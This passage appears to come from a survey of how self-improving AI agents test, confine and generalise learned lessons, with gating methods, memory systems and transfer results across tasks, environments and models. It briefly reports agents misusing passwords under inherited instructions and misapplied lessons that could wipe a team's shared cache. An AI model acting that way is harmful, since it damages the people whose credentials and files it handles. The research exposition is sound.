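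A partial solution is to allow for the judge's errors. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes subtracting two margins from the measured gain, one for sampling error and one for how much the judge might overstate the gain. If the measured gain is 6 points and the margins are 2 and 3 points, the gate counts only 1 point. Estimating the judge's margin requires some cases with trustworthy scores, which may be scarce in tasks that have no verifier.

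### Chance, cost and the price of caution

Small tests can also mislead by chance. If FGSE's falsification probes were random draws, a lesson that fails 10% of the time would still pass all 16 in about 19% of attempts. Zero failures in 16 rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 17%, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean probes. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of their gate that uses confidence bounds, but their default gate uses the raw rates. However, FGSE picks probes that are likely to expose a fault, and with about 8 probes this method found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection did.

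Reusing the same test tasks makes the problem worse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best. The final score overstated accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points when the same 16 test items were used throughout, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items. Two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. That is a reason not to expect much from stricter statistics alone. But the rules only tested whether a gain was real and didn't look for counterexamples, so the result is little evidence for or against falsification probes.

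A strict gate also rejects useful lessons. Cheng and colleagues compared a strict gate, Orthogonal Regression Control, with a looser one based on average public results. When they limited each skill to the type of task it came from, the looser gate accepted 287 changes and the strict gate accepted 63, and the agent scored higher on average with the looser gate. Eleven of the 287 changes lowered the agent's next score, while none of the 63 did. When the agent used a single skill for every type of task, the strict gate did better. How strict a gate should be therefore depends on how widely the agent will use a lesson and how much a temporary loss matters.

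Testing takes computing power too. With FGSE's default settings, testing a lesson on 40 probes takes 80 runs, half with the lesson and half without, and the system may propose three lessons per task. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the full gate needed about four times as many model calls as accepting every well-formed change. All the model calls in the study cost only about $18 because the program-repair tasks were so small. Browser tasks or long coding sessions would cost far more.

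An agent can save some of this effort by stopping early. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each test as a bet. It starts with a stake of one unit and counts only problems that one version solves and the other doesn't. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, so eight wins in a row are enough. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In one set of tests with small models, 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by the simple rule brought no real improvement. The betting rule accepted only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer test problems. Its 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so mistakes can still accumulate over a long run.

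Another way to save effort is to try a change on one promising task first and drop it if it does badly there, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) suggests. If the agent will seldom use a lesson, it may take less effort not to store it.

### What a pass leaves open

A skill can pass its tests and still lower the agent's overall performance. In each of eight runs, the first skill that Orthogonal Regression Control accepted concerned boundary conditions, such as whether to include the endpoints when counting the numbers in a range. All eight skills also passed hidden tests on the same tasks that the gate had used, but six lowered the agent's average score across all types of task. The gate could not detect this harm because it had no earlier batches to check yet. Cheng and colleagues avoided the losses by restricting where the agent used each skill, which is the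 approach of the confinement view.

Testers can only write probes for differences they have thought of, so the testing view relies on the causal and external-validity views to suggest what to vary. If the cache lesson might depend on a fast network, someone should test it on a slow one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot that kept missing the handle of a moka pot and learned to approach from a different angle. The repair worked in new trials of the same task, but a different handle, camera or robot might need a different repair.

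Tang and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the kinds of task from which the probes were drawn. If the tasks in use differ, the failure rate can exceed the guaranteed maximum by up to the total variation distance between the two task distributions, so a distance of 0.3 would raise a 5% maximum to 35%. The true rate might still be 5%, but an agent new to a repository usually doesn't know the distance.

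A pass also applies only to the agent tested and the other lessons it had at the time. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) describes a set of instructions that passed every check with one model but led to misused passwords in 57.5% of runs with a weaker one. Lessons that work separately can interfere with each other. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), 70 of 72 skills would have passed a test on their own, yet every pair interfered when a model had to apply both at once. Those skills were stored in the model's weights, so the result doesn't prove that written lessons would fail, but it is a reason to test them in pairs.

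Small losses can also add up, because FGSE compares each lesson with the current agent. Thirty lessons that each lower performance by the permitted 0.01 (one point) could together lower it by 30 points. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) recommends comparing every change with the agent's original performance, or with its best so far. In simulations where improving one skill often harmed another, agents compared only with their current version lost more than 20 points on some type of task in 20% to 58% of runs. With the recommended comparisons, this happened in under 1% of runs, but the agents also improved less overall. The problem did not appear in the paper's short tests with a real language model, where only about four changes were accepted per run.

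Suppose the cache lesson has passed all its probes in repository A. An agent in repository B can then expect the lesson to work on failures like those in the probes. But if every probe used a private cache, the results are no evidence of how the lesson works with a shared one. FGSE stores the probes and their results with each lesson, so the agent could check whether any probe involved a shared cache. If none did, the agent should test the lesson on a copy of B before touching the team's cache.

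## The confinement view: use a lesson only where it has been shown to help

Testers cannot check a lesson against every setting an agent might meet. Under the confinement view, an agent should therefore use a lesson only in the kind of task that produced it, until there is evidence that the lesson helps elsewhere. The agent in repository B would not receive the cache lesson from A, however well it matched the search, because there is no record of it helping in B. Nobody has to explain why the remedy worked in A or list the ways B might differ. The drawback is that the agent may have to rediscover things it has already learned.

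### The same skill, used everywhere or in one place

Cheng and colleagues measured how much this default helps their program-repair agent. The agent's tasks came from nine families, each with its own repair rule, such as whether to count the endpoints of a range. Over 12 rounds the agent could learn short written skills, and the Orthogonal Regression Control gate decided which to accept. In one design, an accepted skill applied to every family. In the other, the software stored the skill for the family it came from, and any family without its own skill kept the initial instructions.

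Cheng and colleagues' cleanest comparison changed only where the agent used a skill. In each of eight runs, the gate had accepted a single skill, about boundary conditions. They used the programs the agent had already written with this skill and with the initial instructions to work out how it would have scored if only boundary tasks had received the new skill. The proposals, the gate's decisions and the programs stayed the same, so they could not explain a difference in scores. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average the results of hidden tests over a whole run.

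| Where the agent used the accepted skill | Average score | Accepted skills that lowered the next score |
|---|---|---|
| Every family | 0.713 | 6 of 8 |
| Nowhere | 0.775 | – |
| Boundary tasks only | 0.816 | 0 of 8 |

The skill raised scores on boundary tasks by 0.398. It lowered scores by 0.461 in the worst-affected family, by 0.234 on rotation tasks and by 0.148 on tie-breaking tasks. An agent that used the skill on every task did worse than one that had learned nothing.

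The zero in the last row is partly built into the design, since families that keep the initial instructions also keep their scores. The gap of 0.103 between the first and last rows is more informative because it shows how much the score falls when a good skill is sent to the wrong tasks. All eight runs also began with the boundary family, so Cheng and colleagues ran 18 shorter tests in which each family came first twice. The gate accepted five skills, three of which lowered the score when every family received them. The advantage of confinement was smaller in these tests, at 0.041, and the margin of error included zero.

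### When the software has to find the right skill

In a larger experiment of 27 full runs, with the families in random order, the agent could keep learning under each design. Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing a skill without a family label. One picked the stored skill that shared the most words with the task. The other used a classifier to guess the family from the form of a program's inputs and outputs.

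| How the software chose a skill | Average score | Score on final tasks | Skills accepted | Accepted steps that lowered the next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.793 | 0.764 | – | – |
| One skill for every family | 0.785 | 0.743 | 12 | 6 |
| Known family label | 0.848 | 0.862 | 63 | 0 |
| Most words in common | 0.822 | 0.801 | 49 | 8 |
| Guessed family | 0.810 | 0.805 | 46 | 8 |

Confinement by label did best, but both rougher methods still beat an agent that never learned. A further test suggests this is because the right skill helps much more than a wrong one hurts. When Cheng and colleagues kept the final skills fixed and deliberately supplied the wrong one, the score on the final tasks fell from 0.764 to 0.686, a loss of about 0.08 per task. The right skills raised the same score by 0.098, even though the agents had learned skills for only 63 of the 243 combinations of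 run and family. The gain therefore averaged about 0.38 on tasks that had a matching skill. A method that often picks the wrong skill can still raise the average score under these conditions, but the balance would be different if a wrong skill could do more harm, such as deleting a team's files.

Labeling skills in the prompt was a weaker safeguard than having the software choose the skill. An agent that received all its skills at once, each labeled with its family, and was told to apply only the relevant ones scored 0.056 lower than another agent that received only the matching skill. Part of that gap arose because the two agents went on to learn different skills. With the skills held fixed, the gap was 0.028, barely distinguishable from zero.

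The benefit also depended on the model. Cheng and colleagues repeated the 27 runs with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.909 without learning anything. No design accepted more than two skills across all the runs, so there was little to confine, and every design scored between 0.909 and 0.916.

### Writing the boundary into the lesson

Few real tasks come with a family label. Another way to confine a lesson is to store it with a use condition, which describes when to apply it, and an avoid condition, which describes when not to. The cache lesson's use condition might be that the same tests pass in a fresh copy of the repository, and its avoid condition might be that other people share the cache. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea, which is older than language models, to reinforcement learning, where a reusable routine can come with an "initiation set" of the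 states in which an agent may start it.

Lin and colleagues compared several ways of writing skills for agents that use software tools. A full skill contained a procedure, conditions for use, warning signs, avoidance rules and notes on recovering from errors. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, a mid-sized model succeeded on 62.5% of tasks without memory, 66.1% with procedures alone and 76.2% with full skills. With only procedures and conditions for use, it succeeded on 60.1%, less than without memory. A condition that describes only when a skill applies may give the model another reason to use it.

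Some of the improvement came from software rather than the written conditions. The full system could block a tool call that broke an avoid rule, and it gave a hint after an error. In a test on AppWorld with a small model, the success rate was 29.8% with no memory, 29.2% with the written boundaries but no error hints, and 36.3% with the full system. With the largest model tested, full skills beat plain procedures by less than two points.

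### How DiscernMem learns a boundary

Lin and colleagues' conditions come from records of past runs and don't change with later use. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscernMem, a system that revises its conditions. It works with teams of agents, in which one might write an answer and another criticise it. Each memory belongs to one role in the team and consists of a rule, conditions for using it and conditions for avoiding it.

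After the team finishes a task, the system replays the whole task twice with the same settings, once with only the memory in question and once with no memories. If the team scores clearly worse with the memory, a language model compares the memory's conditions with what its owner could see before acting. The system then responds in one of three ways:

- If the task lay outside the conditions, it blames the use and keeps the rule. Where the model can name an observable feature that made the task unsuitable, it adds that feature as an avoid condition.
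- If the task lay within the conditions, the model looks for a specific fault in the rule, such as a missing step, by comparing the two runs. If it finds one, the system tries to repair the rule.
- If the model finds no fault, the rule stays as it is, although the bad result remains on its record.

A repaired rule must do at least as well, within a small tolerance, as both the old rule and using no memory. It must do so on the task that exposed the fault, on up to two tasks where the memory had helped before, and on one related task. The system widens a memory's use conditions only after the memory has helped on at least two different tasks, and it bases the new condition on what those tasks had in common.

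Two cases show why it matters whether a rule is faulty or was only applied to the wrong task. In a planning puzzle, one rule allowed an agent to drop a ball only if the target location was "reachable and valid". The agent never received that information, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball, and the team's score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. The system deleted that condition. In the other case, a critic had learned to keep only the main director when a film listed several. On a question about who composed the music for *Step Across the Border*, the critic rejected the correct answer, Fred Frith, because it treated the question as one about directors. The rule was sound for questions about directors, so the system kept it, and it helped with later ones.

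### Small gains behind a large table

Hao and colleagues tested DiscernMem in three frameworks for running teams of agents, on planning puzzles, programming problems and two sets of factual questions. It had the highest average score in all three frameworks, ahead of the best earlier method by 0.70, 0.51 and 4.32 points out of 100. It led on planning and programming in every framework, but its results on factual questions were mixed. In one framework it scored 67.7 and 40.9 on the two sets, while the best earlier methods scored 71.0 and 47.2.

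The reported gains over having no memory are much larger, but the no-memory scores come from another paper. When Hao and colleagues ran their own system in one framework without giving the agents memories, it did far better than those published scores.

| Task | No memory, published score | No memory, Hao and colleagues' own run | DiscernMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 16.39 | 26.43 | 29.15 |
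| Programming | 68.40 | 80.75 | 81.60 |

Compared with the researchers' own runs, the gains shrink from about 13 points to 2.7 in planning and 0.9 in programming. Each score comes from a single run, and the planning test had only 60 puzzles, so the planning gain could be partly chance. When the researchers hid the conditions and let roles use each other's memories, the planning score fell to 27.40. When the system stored repairs without testing them, the score fell to 26.31, about the same as with no memory. Testing the repairs therefore mattered at least as much as the boundaries.

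The method also tends to restrict lessons too narrowly. DiscernMem never removes an avoid condition, however well the memory performs later, and an avoid condition overrides any use condition. One mistaken diagnosis can therefore permanently block a good rule from tasks where it would help. If the model blames a failure on how a rule was used when the rule itself is faulty, the rule does not get repaired. Because all the evidence comes from replays, the method does not suit tasks that an agent cannot repeat or that a program cannot score.

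### Developers who copy context between projects

People who work with coding agents often do the opposite of confinement. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who use such agents on several projects. Ten usually carried old context documents into a new project almost unchanged and trusted the agent to interpret them. The agent often behaved unexpectedly. Nine wanted guidance on which memories to reuse unchanged, which to rewrite and which to leave behind.

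Zhang and colleagues built a system, also called MemoSync, in which every memory applies to a person, a project or a single session. To move a memory between projects, a language model strips out the details of the old project and rewrites the rest for the new one. The developer sees the original, the general version and the new version before accepting the change. In one example, a rule from a billing service becomes the general advice "Never trust client-submitted totals; recompute them on the server", and then an instruction for a particular online shop.

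In a trial, 132 people each built two rental applications with a coding agent. Those using MemoSync earned 59.8% of the available points on average, compared with 51.1% for people who kept a shared text file of instructions and 47.7% for people using an automatic memory that copied everything from the first project into the second.

However, the trial is weak evidence for confinement, because MemoSync's users were already ahead in the first session, before there was another project to copy from. At the start of the second project, stored memories had the scope the user wanted about as often with MemoSync (68.0%) as with the automatic memory (69.7%). Zhang and colleagues say this is because the two projects used the same tools and had much the same structure, so carrying everything over caused few conflicts. A fairer test would pair projects whose conventions conflict.

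### Replacing the label with a record of help

Cheng and colleagues' best result depended on knowing each task's family, and the score dropped when a classifier had to guess. A defender of confinement can reply that an agent doesn't need named families if it records where a lesson made a difference. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, built such a system, SkillApt, which leaves a skill out of the prompt unless past comparisons favour it. They ran an agent with and without each of 20 skills on 12 problems in logic or medical calculation. For a new problem, SkillApt takes the five most similar past problems for that skill and calculates

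p = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the similarity of past problem *j* to the new one. The value of yⱼ is 1 if the skill turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it did the reverse, and 0.5 if it made no difference. SkillApt loads the skill only if p is above 0.5. With no evidence, p is 0.5, so SkillApt does not load it.

On 160 new problems, the agent was right 81.9% of the time without skills and 91.3% of the time with SkillApt, which loaded a skill for 26.3% of the problems. The agent also reached 91.3% when a language model judged from the text of the problem and the skill, but that model loaded a skill for 98.8% of the problems. Compared with the language model's choices, confinement reduced the text the agent processed per problem by a third but did not improve accuracy.

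Most of the selectivity came from comparing the agent's results with and without the skill. Of the 240 comparisons, the agent was right with and without the skill in 204, and only 23 of its 227 successes with a skill depended on having it. When the researchers gave SkillApt only the successes and failures with the skill, it loaded skills for 99.4% of problems. A confinement rule that allows a lesson wherever the agent has succeeded with it would have the same flaw, and would count A's record of passing tests as proof that clearing the cache works.

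When a language model condensed the same comparisons into short written conditions, accuracy fell to 85.6%, which is a reason to store the counts as well as the wording. When SkillApt ignored similarity and used any five past problems for a skill, accuracy was 89.4%, not significantly different from the full version. SkillApt may therefore have learned more about which skills help at all than about where each one helps. An agent that has just arrived in B also has no comparisons from B.

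### Useful lessons that stay at home

Confining a lesson to the context where it was learned sometimes prevents it from helping in others. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that sharing memories across different kinds of programming task raised average performance by 3.7%. Defenders of confinement can answer that it is only a default and that evidence can widen a lesson's scope, but an agent that never uses the lesson elsewhere will not produce that evidence.

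DiscernMem avoids this problem by being less strict than the view it supports. It retrieves memories by similarity, so an agent may receive one whose use conditions don't match the task, and a success there counts towards widening those conditions. This tests the memory on a scored task, where a harmful memory can lower the agent's score. An agent that can copy its environment could run the test in the copy instead, without risk to anyone's work.

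### Families that follow the topic and not the cause

Confinement works only as well as its task families are defined, and people usually define them by topic. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) gives an example of a lesson that fits the topic but rests on an outdated assumption. A shopping agent has learned to find the cheapest acceptable item in each category and add up the prices. Then the shop introduces a discount for buying two particular items together. The cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers together cost $8, but a more expensive pair costs $7 after the discount. The task is still in the same family, so confinement would allow the lesson.

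In Cao's tests, the outdated lesson did no harm. A small model chose the $7 pair without the lesson and with each of three versions of it, and none of the errors Cao predicted appeared in 32 runs. But the prompt stated every price and the discount rule, and the model answered each version of a task only once, so the tests could not reveal a stale cache.

A family could instead consist of tasks that share a procedure or a cause of failure. *SkillRubric* (2026) describes a system that groups skills by their descriptions, guidance and checking criteria, because tasks that look different may rely on the same procedure. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) offers some evidence that causes matter more than topics. Skills written after failures on 16 tasks raised success by 9 to 17 points on 86 new tasks with different customers and orders. The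 skills helped only where the new tasks still contained the kind of failure the skills were meant to repair.

For the cache lesson, the right family is failures caused by a stale cache, which occur in both repositories. A fifth of A's failures have other causes, and clearing the cache makes those slightly worse. A tenth of B's failures do come from a stale cache. If the agent in B first ran the tests in a fresh copy and cleared the cache only when they passed there, it would gain about 0.08 per failure on average (a tenth of 0.8), ignoring the time and compute the check takes. If it cleared the cache after every failure, it would lose 0.10. Using the lesson only in A gives B neither the gain nor the loss, so it is sensible for B only when the check takes more time and compute than the 0.08 gain is worth.

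## The generality view: lessons stated broadly enough carry over

On the generality view, an agent can reuse a lesson in a new context if the wording is broad enough to apply there, and it can work out the local details itself. The lesson "when a test run fails, clear the build cache" does harm in repository B because stale caches cause few of B's failures. A broader lesson would work in both repositories: "When a failure makes no sense, run the tests in a fresh copy before you change anything." It doesn't matter how often B's caches go stale, because the agent finds out the cause as it goes.

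If many lessons carry over when stated broadly, it is wasteful to confine them to the context where they were learned. Current models can read an unfamiliar web page or error message without a separate rule for each one. But they often lack sound habits, such as checking a second source, and these habits are useful almost everywhere. An agent that uses a habit only in the project where it learned it has to relearn it in every new project, when it knows least about its surroundings.

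Several experiments support this view, but they differ in whether the lesson is reused on a new task, in a new environment, or by a different model. A lesson can remain useful after one of these changes but not the others.

### A new task

Alzubi and colleagues tested whether a search skill written for one benchmark would help on another. On SealQA, a benchmark of factual questions for which web searches return conflicting or misleading results, their agent tended to stop searching too early. In response, their system wrote a skill that has the agent list the possible meanings of an ambiguous term, check at least three independent sources, and reword a search at least three times before giving up. On 128 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the unedited skill raised accuracy from 43.5% to 48.8%.

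That gain of 5.3 points is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. Both benchmarks also consist of hard questions, on which persistence usually helps, so they wouldn't show the time an agent would waste by insisting on three sources for a shop's opening hours.

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMoSkill*, describe a system in which the agent reads one general skill on every task and at most one of several specialised skills. They trained it on household chores in a text simulation, leaving out one family of tasks, then tested it on that family. Across three models and two omitted families, the agents solved at most three fewer tasks, out of 17 or 18, than agents whose training had included the family. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, solved 14 of 17 tasks in one omitted family, though without skills it had solved only 32% of chores overall.

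A skill from a related task doesn't always make an agent more reliable. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a skill from a different task to agents that control a simulated robot. For example, an agent that had to put two moka pots on a stove received a skill for turning on the stove and placing one. With such a skill, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on its first try 44% of the time, up from 30% without one. The first-try success rate of Anthropic's Opus 5 went from 60% to 56%, a difference of two runs out of 50, but its average run time fell from 77 minutes to about 44.

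### A new environment

Advice about procedure can carry over to a new scene even when the objects have moved. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes SimplEvo, a system in which GPT-6 Astra moves a simulated robot's arms directly, using camera images. After each of up to 15 practice runs at a task, the model rewrites a file of notes on the procedure, how to recognise success and how to recover from mistakes. The researchers then froze the notes and tested the model on other scenes.

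The model was tested on 15 tasks, with some layouts that had appeared in practice and others that had not. With its notes, it succeeded 83.1% of the time on familiar layouts and 87.5% on new ones. Without them, it succeeded 73.8% of the time on familiar layouts and 63.1% on new ones. On a second benchmark, its success rate with notes was 52% both in standard scenes and in scenes with randomised backgrounds, lighting and objects.

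Along with general lessons, these notes included positions and commands from the practice runs, but the prompt presented them as hypotheses to check against the current camera view. The model rarely reused the positions. In a typical run, only 11% of the points it moved the arms to were within a centimetre of a stored one.

Each task also had its own notes, so the lessons were worded generally but kept within one task. The results are good evidence that advice on inserting a peg works when the peg is somewhere else, but they don't show whether that advice would help with collecting coffee beans.

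In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the simulator as well as the tasks. Their agents built a library of code and notes while doing easier robot tasks, then used it in RoboLab, a set of 105 tasks with different physics software and different commands. Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded on 30.1% of RoboLab tests without a library and 51.9% with one. The library kept growing during RoboLab, so part of that gain came from lessons learned there.

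One inherited routine finds the long axis of a banana and grips across it. Kimi K3 succeeded at putting a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all ten tests with this routine and in none without a library. Wang and colleagues conclude that routines for grasping and control carry over between tasks and simulators, while complete solutions to particular tasks do not.

### A new model

A company that replaces its agent's model will usually want to keep the lessons. Feng, Tang and colleagues trained a separate library for each of three models, then gave each library to the other two. These are the success rates on household chores:

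| Model doing the task | No library | Library trained for Qwen3.5-4B | Library trained for Qwen3-32B | Library trained for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.1% | 88.1% | 82.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 76.9% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 91.0% | 87.3% | 95.5% |

Across this and two other benchmarks, all 18 transfers between models beat using no skill, by 2.9 to 50 points, but none beat a library trained for the receiving model. Each library was tested on the benchmark it was trained on, so only the model changed.

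In *SEAR*, GPT-5.6 Sol did better with another model's library than with its own. On RoboLab, it succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's. This is still compatible with the result in *EvoMoSkill*, where each model did best with the library that addressed its own failures. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all of those libraries, so they differed mainly in whose failures they addressed. In *SEAR*, each model wrote its own library, and some wrote better ones than others. Wang and colleagues found that mistaken beliefs also passed from one task to the next, which can make a library worse than having no library.

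Weaker models often gain from a stronger model's lessons. Kimi K3's first-try success on a set of simulated robot tasks rose from 12% to between 42% and 66% when Xie and colleagues gave it skills from four other models. The skills were for the same tasks, and one of the five starting positions in the test had been used to build the skill.

SimplEvo's notes from GPT-6 Astra raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from 23.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose only from 0.8% to 13.1%, partly because the notes didn't cover a mistake it often made. When lifting an object, DeepSeek often set the gripper to the object's width, so it didn't squeeze. GPT-6 Astra nearly always closed the gripper fully, so it never had to correct this mistake and never wrote about it. Yao and colleagues conclude that habits a model doesn't state are not passed on. The writer had no reason to mention something that never varied, as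 with repository A's fast network.

The same skills can also lead models to work differently. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, gave several models the same expert-written skills for five robot tasks and let them revise their programs twice. Opus 5 improved from 45% to 74%, while GPT-6 Astra improved only from 43% to 48%. New code made up 24% of Opus 5's first programs, but only 4% to 7% of those written by GPT-6 Astra and three other models that improved little. Chen and colleagues describe expert skills as a scaffold for some models and a boundary for others. New code and improvement are only correlated, though, and the models that wrote little new code may have been worse at working out why a program had failed.

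### Smaller lessons, in words or code

If some lessons carry over better than others, an agent needs to know how to write those. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, compared skills that summarise a whole task with skills that summarise one part of it, such as finding a contact's email address. They stored each kind as either text or code and tested 11 models on everyday apps, office documents and data analysis. The agents that used part-task skills also planned their work in parts, so the researchers compared each agent with the same agent without skills.

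| What each skill covers | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Part of a task | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills learned from whole tasks hurt performance on average, while skills learned from parts of tasks helped slightly. The agent that worked on whole tasks did better on all three benchmarks with part-task skills than with its own, which suggests that the skills themselves made a difference, and not just the planning. Different tasks often share steps, so a lesson about one step has more chances to be useful than a lesson about a whole task.

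Results vary a lot around these averages, so someone who runs a single agent needs the result for that agent. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues give separate results on each benchmark for nine of the models. Text skills from parts of tasks lowered success in 8 of these 27 combinations of model and benchmark, although many of the losses were small enough to be chance. GPT-OSS-120B alone accounts for nearly half the average loss from whole-task code. Its success on everyday apps fell from 27.3% to 1.0%. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dropped from 68.1% to 58.0% on everyday apps with whole-task text skills.

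Text isn't always better than code, either. Xie and colleagues' robot skills contain both. Removing the code cut GPT-5.6 Sol's first-try success from 67.5% to 15.0%, while Opus 5's rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70.0%. Code saves a model from having to work out details again, which is useful when those details still apply.

### Short advice or complete records

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) compared complete records of past runs with short advice that a model had drawn from them. An agent practised 200 easier tasks and then 200 harder ones, and stored lessons from both. In the household simulation, the easier tasks were to put an object somewhere, and the harder ones required the object to be clean. A second pair of tasks was set in a simple grid world. The table shows success on 100 new harder tasks. Results for agents with a memory are averages over two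 runs.

| Setting | What the agent stored | No memory | Practice on harder tasks only | Practice on easier tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Complete records | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Household | Short advice | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| Grid world | Complete records | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Grid world | Short advice | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Adding complete records from the easier tasks lowered success by 9.5 and 7.5 points, while adding advice from them raised it by 6.5 and 9.0. Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract advice is safer to reuse on other tasks. But in the household simulation the two kinds of memory ended up almost level, and when all the practice was on the harder tasks, complete records did much better, because abstraction removed useful detail along with the misleading detail.

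The harm from complete records fell almost entirely on tasks the agent could not solve without memory. In the household simulation, records from easier tasks raised success by 4.6 points on the 54 tasks it could already solve and lowered it by 26.1 points on the other 46. Short advice improved both groups. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent relies most on its memory when it doesn't know what to do, so bad guidance hurts most then. Good average results could therefore hide harm on the tasks the memory was meant to help with.

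### Abstract and unconditional are different things

The finding that abstract advice is safer seems to conflict with one from the testing view. Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons with no clear conditions did more harm than specific ones. The two findings are compatible, because a lesson can be broad in two ways. It is abstract if it leaves out particulars, such as names, places and exact commands. It is unconditional if it leaves out when to apply it. An agent can write the cache lesson in any of four ways:

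| | No condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular** | Delete the folder build/cache. | If the tests fail after a compiler upgrade, delete the folder build/cache. |
| **Abstract** | When something fails, clear stored files and try again. | If a failure disappears in a fresh copy, look for stale stored files and clear them. |

Hu and colleagues compared detailed records with abstract advice, while the lessons that Tang and colleagues found most harmful were both broad and unconditional. The difference between making a lesson abstract and leaving out its conditions could explain how both findings are true, but neither study varied the two separately, so they don't show that it does.

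An example from Hu and colleagues shows that a lesson can be abstract and still fail to carry over. After putting a bowl on a fridge, the model wrote that once the agent has picked up an object, it should go directly to the destination "to avoid unnecessary steps". This advice is abstract, since it mentions neither the bowl nor the fridge, but it is wrong for the harder tasks, where the agent has to clean the object on the way. It holds only when nothing needs doing first, which was true of every easier task. Advice from the easier tasks still helped on average, perhaps because most of it concerned where to look for things.

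Abstraction is meant to remove incidental details, but a model that has seen only one kind of task can't always tell which details are incidental. A product's name probably doesn't matter to a lesson about online shopping, but whether a cache is private matters a great deal to a lesson about clearing it. Because every cache in A was private, that detail would look as incidental there as the product's name.

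A measure of generality can have the same weakness. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues score each skill by comparing its text with the descriptions of *N* tasks. If cⱼ is the skill's similarity to task *j*, then

specificity = the probability that the largest cⱼ is at least as high as the similarity between two random tasks

abstractness = exp(H) / N

utility = specificity × abstractness

Here H is the entropy of the similarities after they are normalized to sum to 1, and exp(H) is in effect the number of tasks to which the skill is relevant. Abstractness is 1 if the skill is equally relevant to all N tasks and 1/N if it is relevant to only one. Neither specificity nor abstractness predicted success alone, but their product did. Agents that worked in parts succeeded on 22.8% of tasks where they retrieved the lowest-scoring skills and 31.0% of tasks where they retrieved the highest-scoring ones. Agents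 also did better with the higher-scoring half of a library than with the lower-scoring half.

The score may help tidy a library, but it compares wording, so it can't show whether a lesson fits a new context. If people word their requests the same way in A and B, the cache lesson gets the same score in both, even though the lesson helps in A and does harm in B.

Adding a condition helps only if the system uses it well. Hu and colleagues also tried storing each piece of advice separately, with a short description of when to use it. In the grid world, practice on the easier tasks then raised success on the harder ones by 15 points, from 32% to 47%. This was the largest gain in the study, but the agent succeeded 49% of the time with no memory. The software used the descriptions only to search for advice, so the experiment tested retrieval, not whether an agent respects a condition it has read.

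The search skill from Alzubi and colleagues includes a condition. Its description lists web research, ambiguous terms and questions that involve counting as reasons to use it. SimplEvo's prompt set a different kind of condition by requiring the model to check the notes against what it could see. Two of the best examples of general lessons that carried over therefore came with conditions.

### What general wording can't supply

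A lesson stated in general terms is not necessarily useful. Feng, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a single skill for each of five benchmarks, using a description of the benchmark, some example tasks and records of answers. Nobody tested or revised these skills. When five models used them, the skills improved results in 9 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, worsened them in 11 and made no difference in 5. The researchers' full system, which tests its revisions and chooses a specialised skill for each task, improved results in all 25.

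A further comparison, on three benchmarks and three models, suggests that general and confined lessons work best together. Replacing the full system with a single skill used for every task lowered the score by 6.8 points on average, and removing only the general skill lowered it by 4.7.

General lessons may also be safe because they contain little that a good model doesn't already know. Advice to look for a cup on the countertop will rarely mislead an agent or help a capable one. In SEAR, libraries added an average of 12.0 points where a model succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without one, but only 0.9 points where it already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

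Most of these experiments held constant many things that would vary between real workplaces. The household chores share the same objects and commands, and SimplEvo practised and was tested on the same robots. In terms of the causal view, the mechanisms the lessons depended on probably had no selection nodes. The results show that agents can ignore superficial differences, but provide little evidence about differences that reverse a lesson's effect.

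The agent in A could keep the fresh-copy test as its general lesson and store the exact command and results alongside it, as SimplEvo's notes do with positions. An agent in B could then use the method without copying the command. But the lesson would still contain no warning about shared caches.

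## How misapplied lessons do harm, and how often

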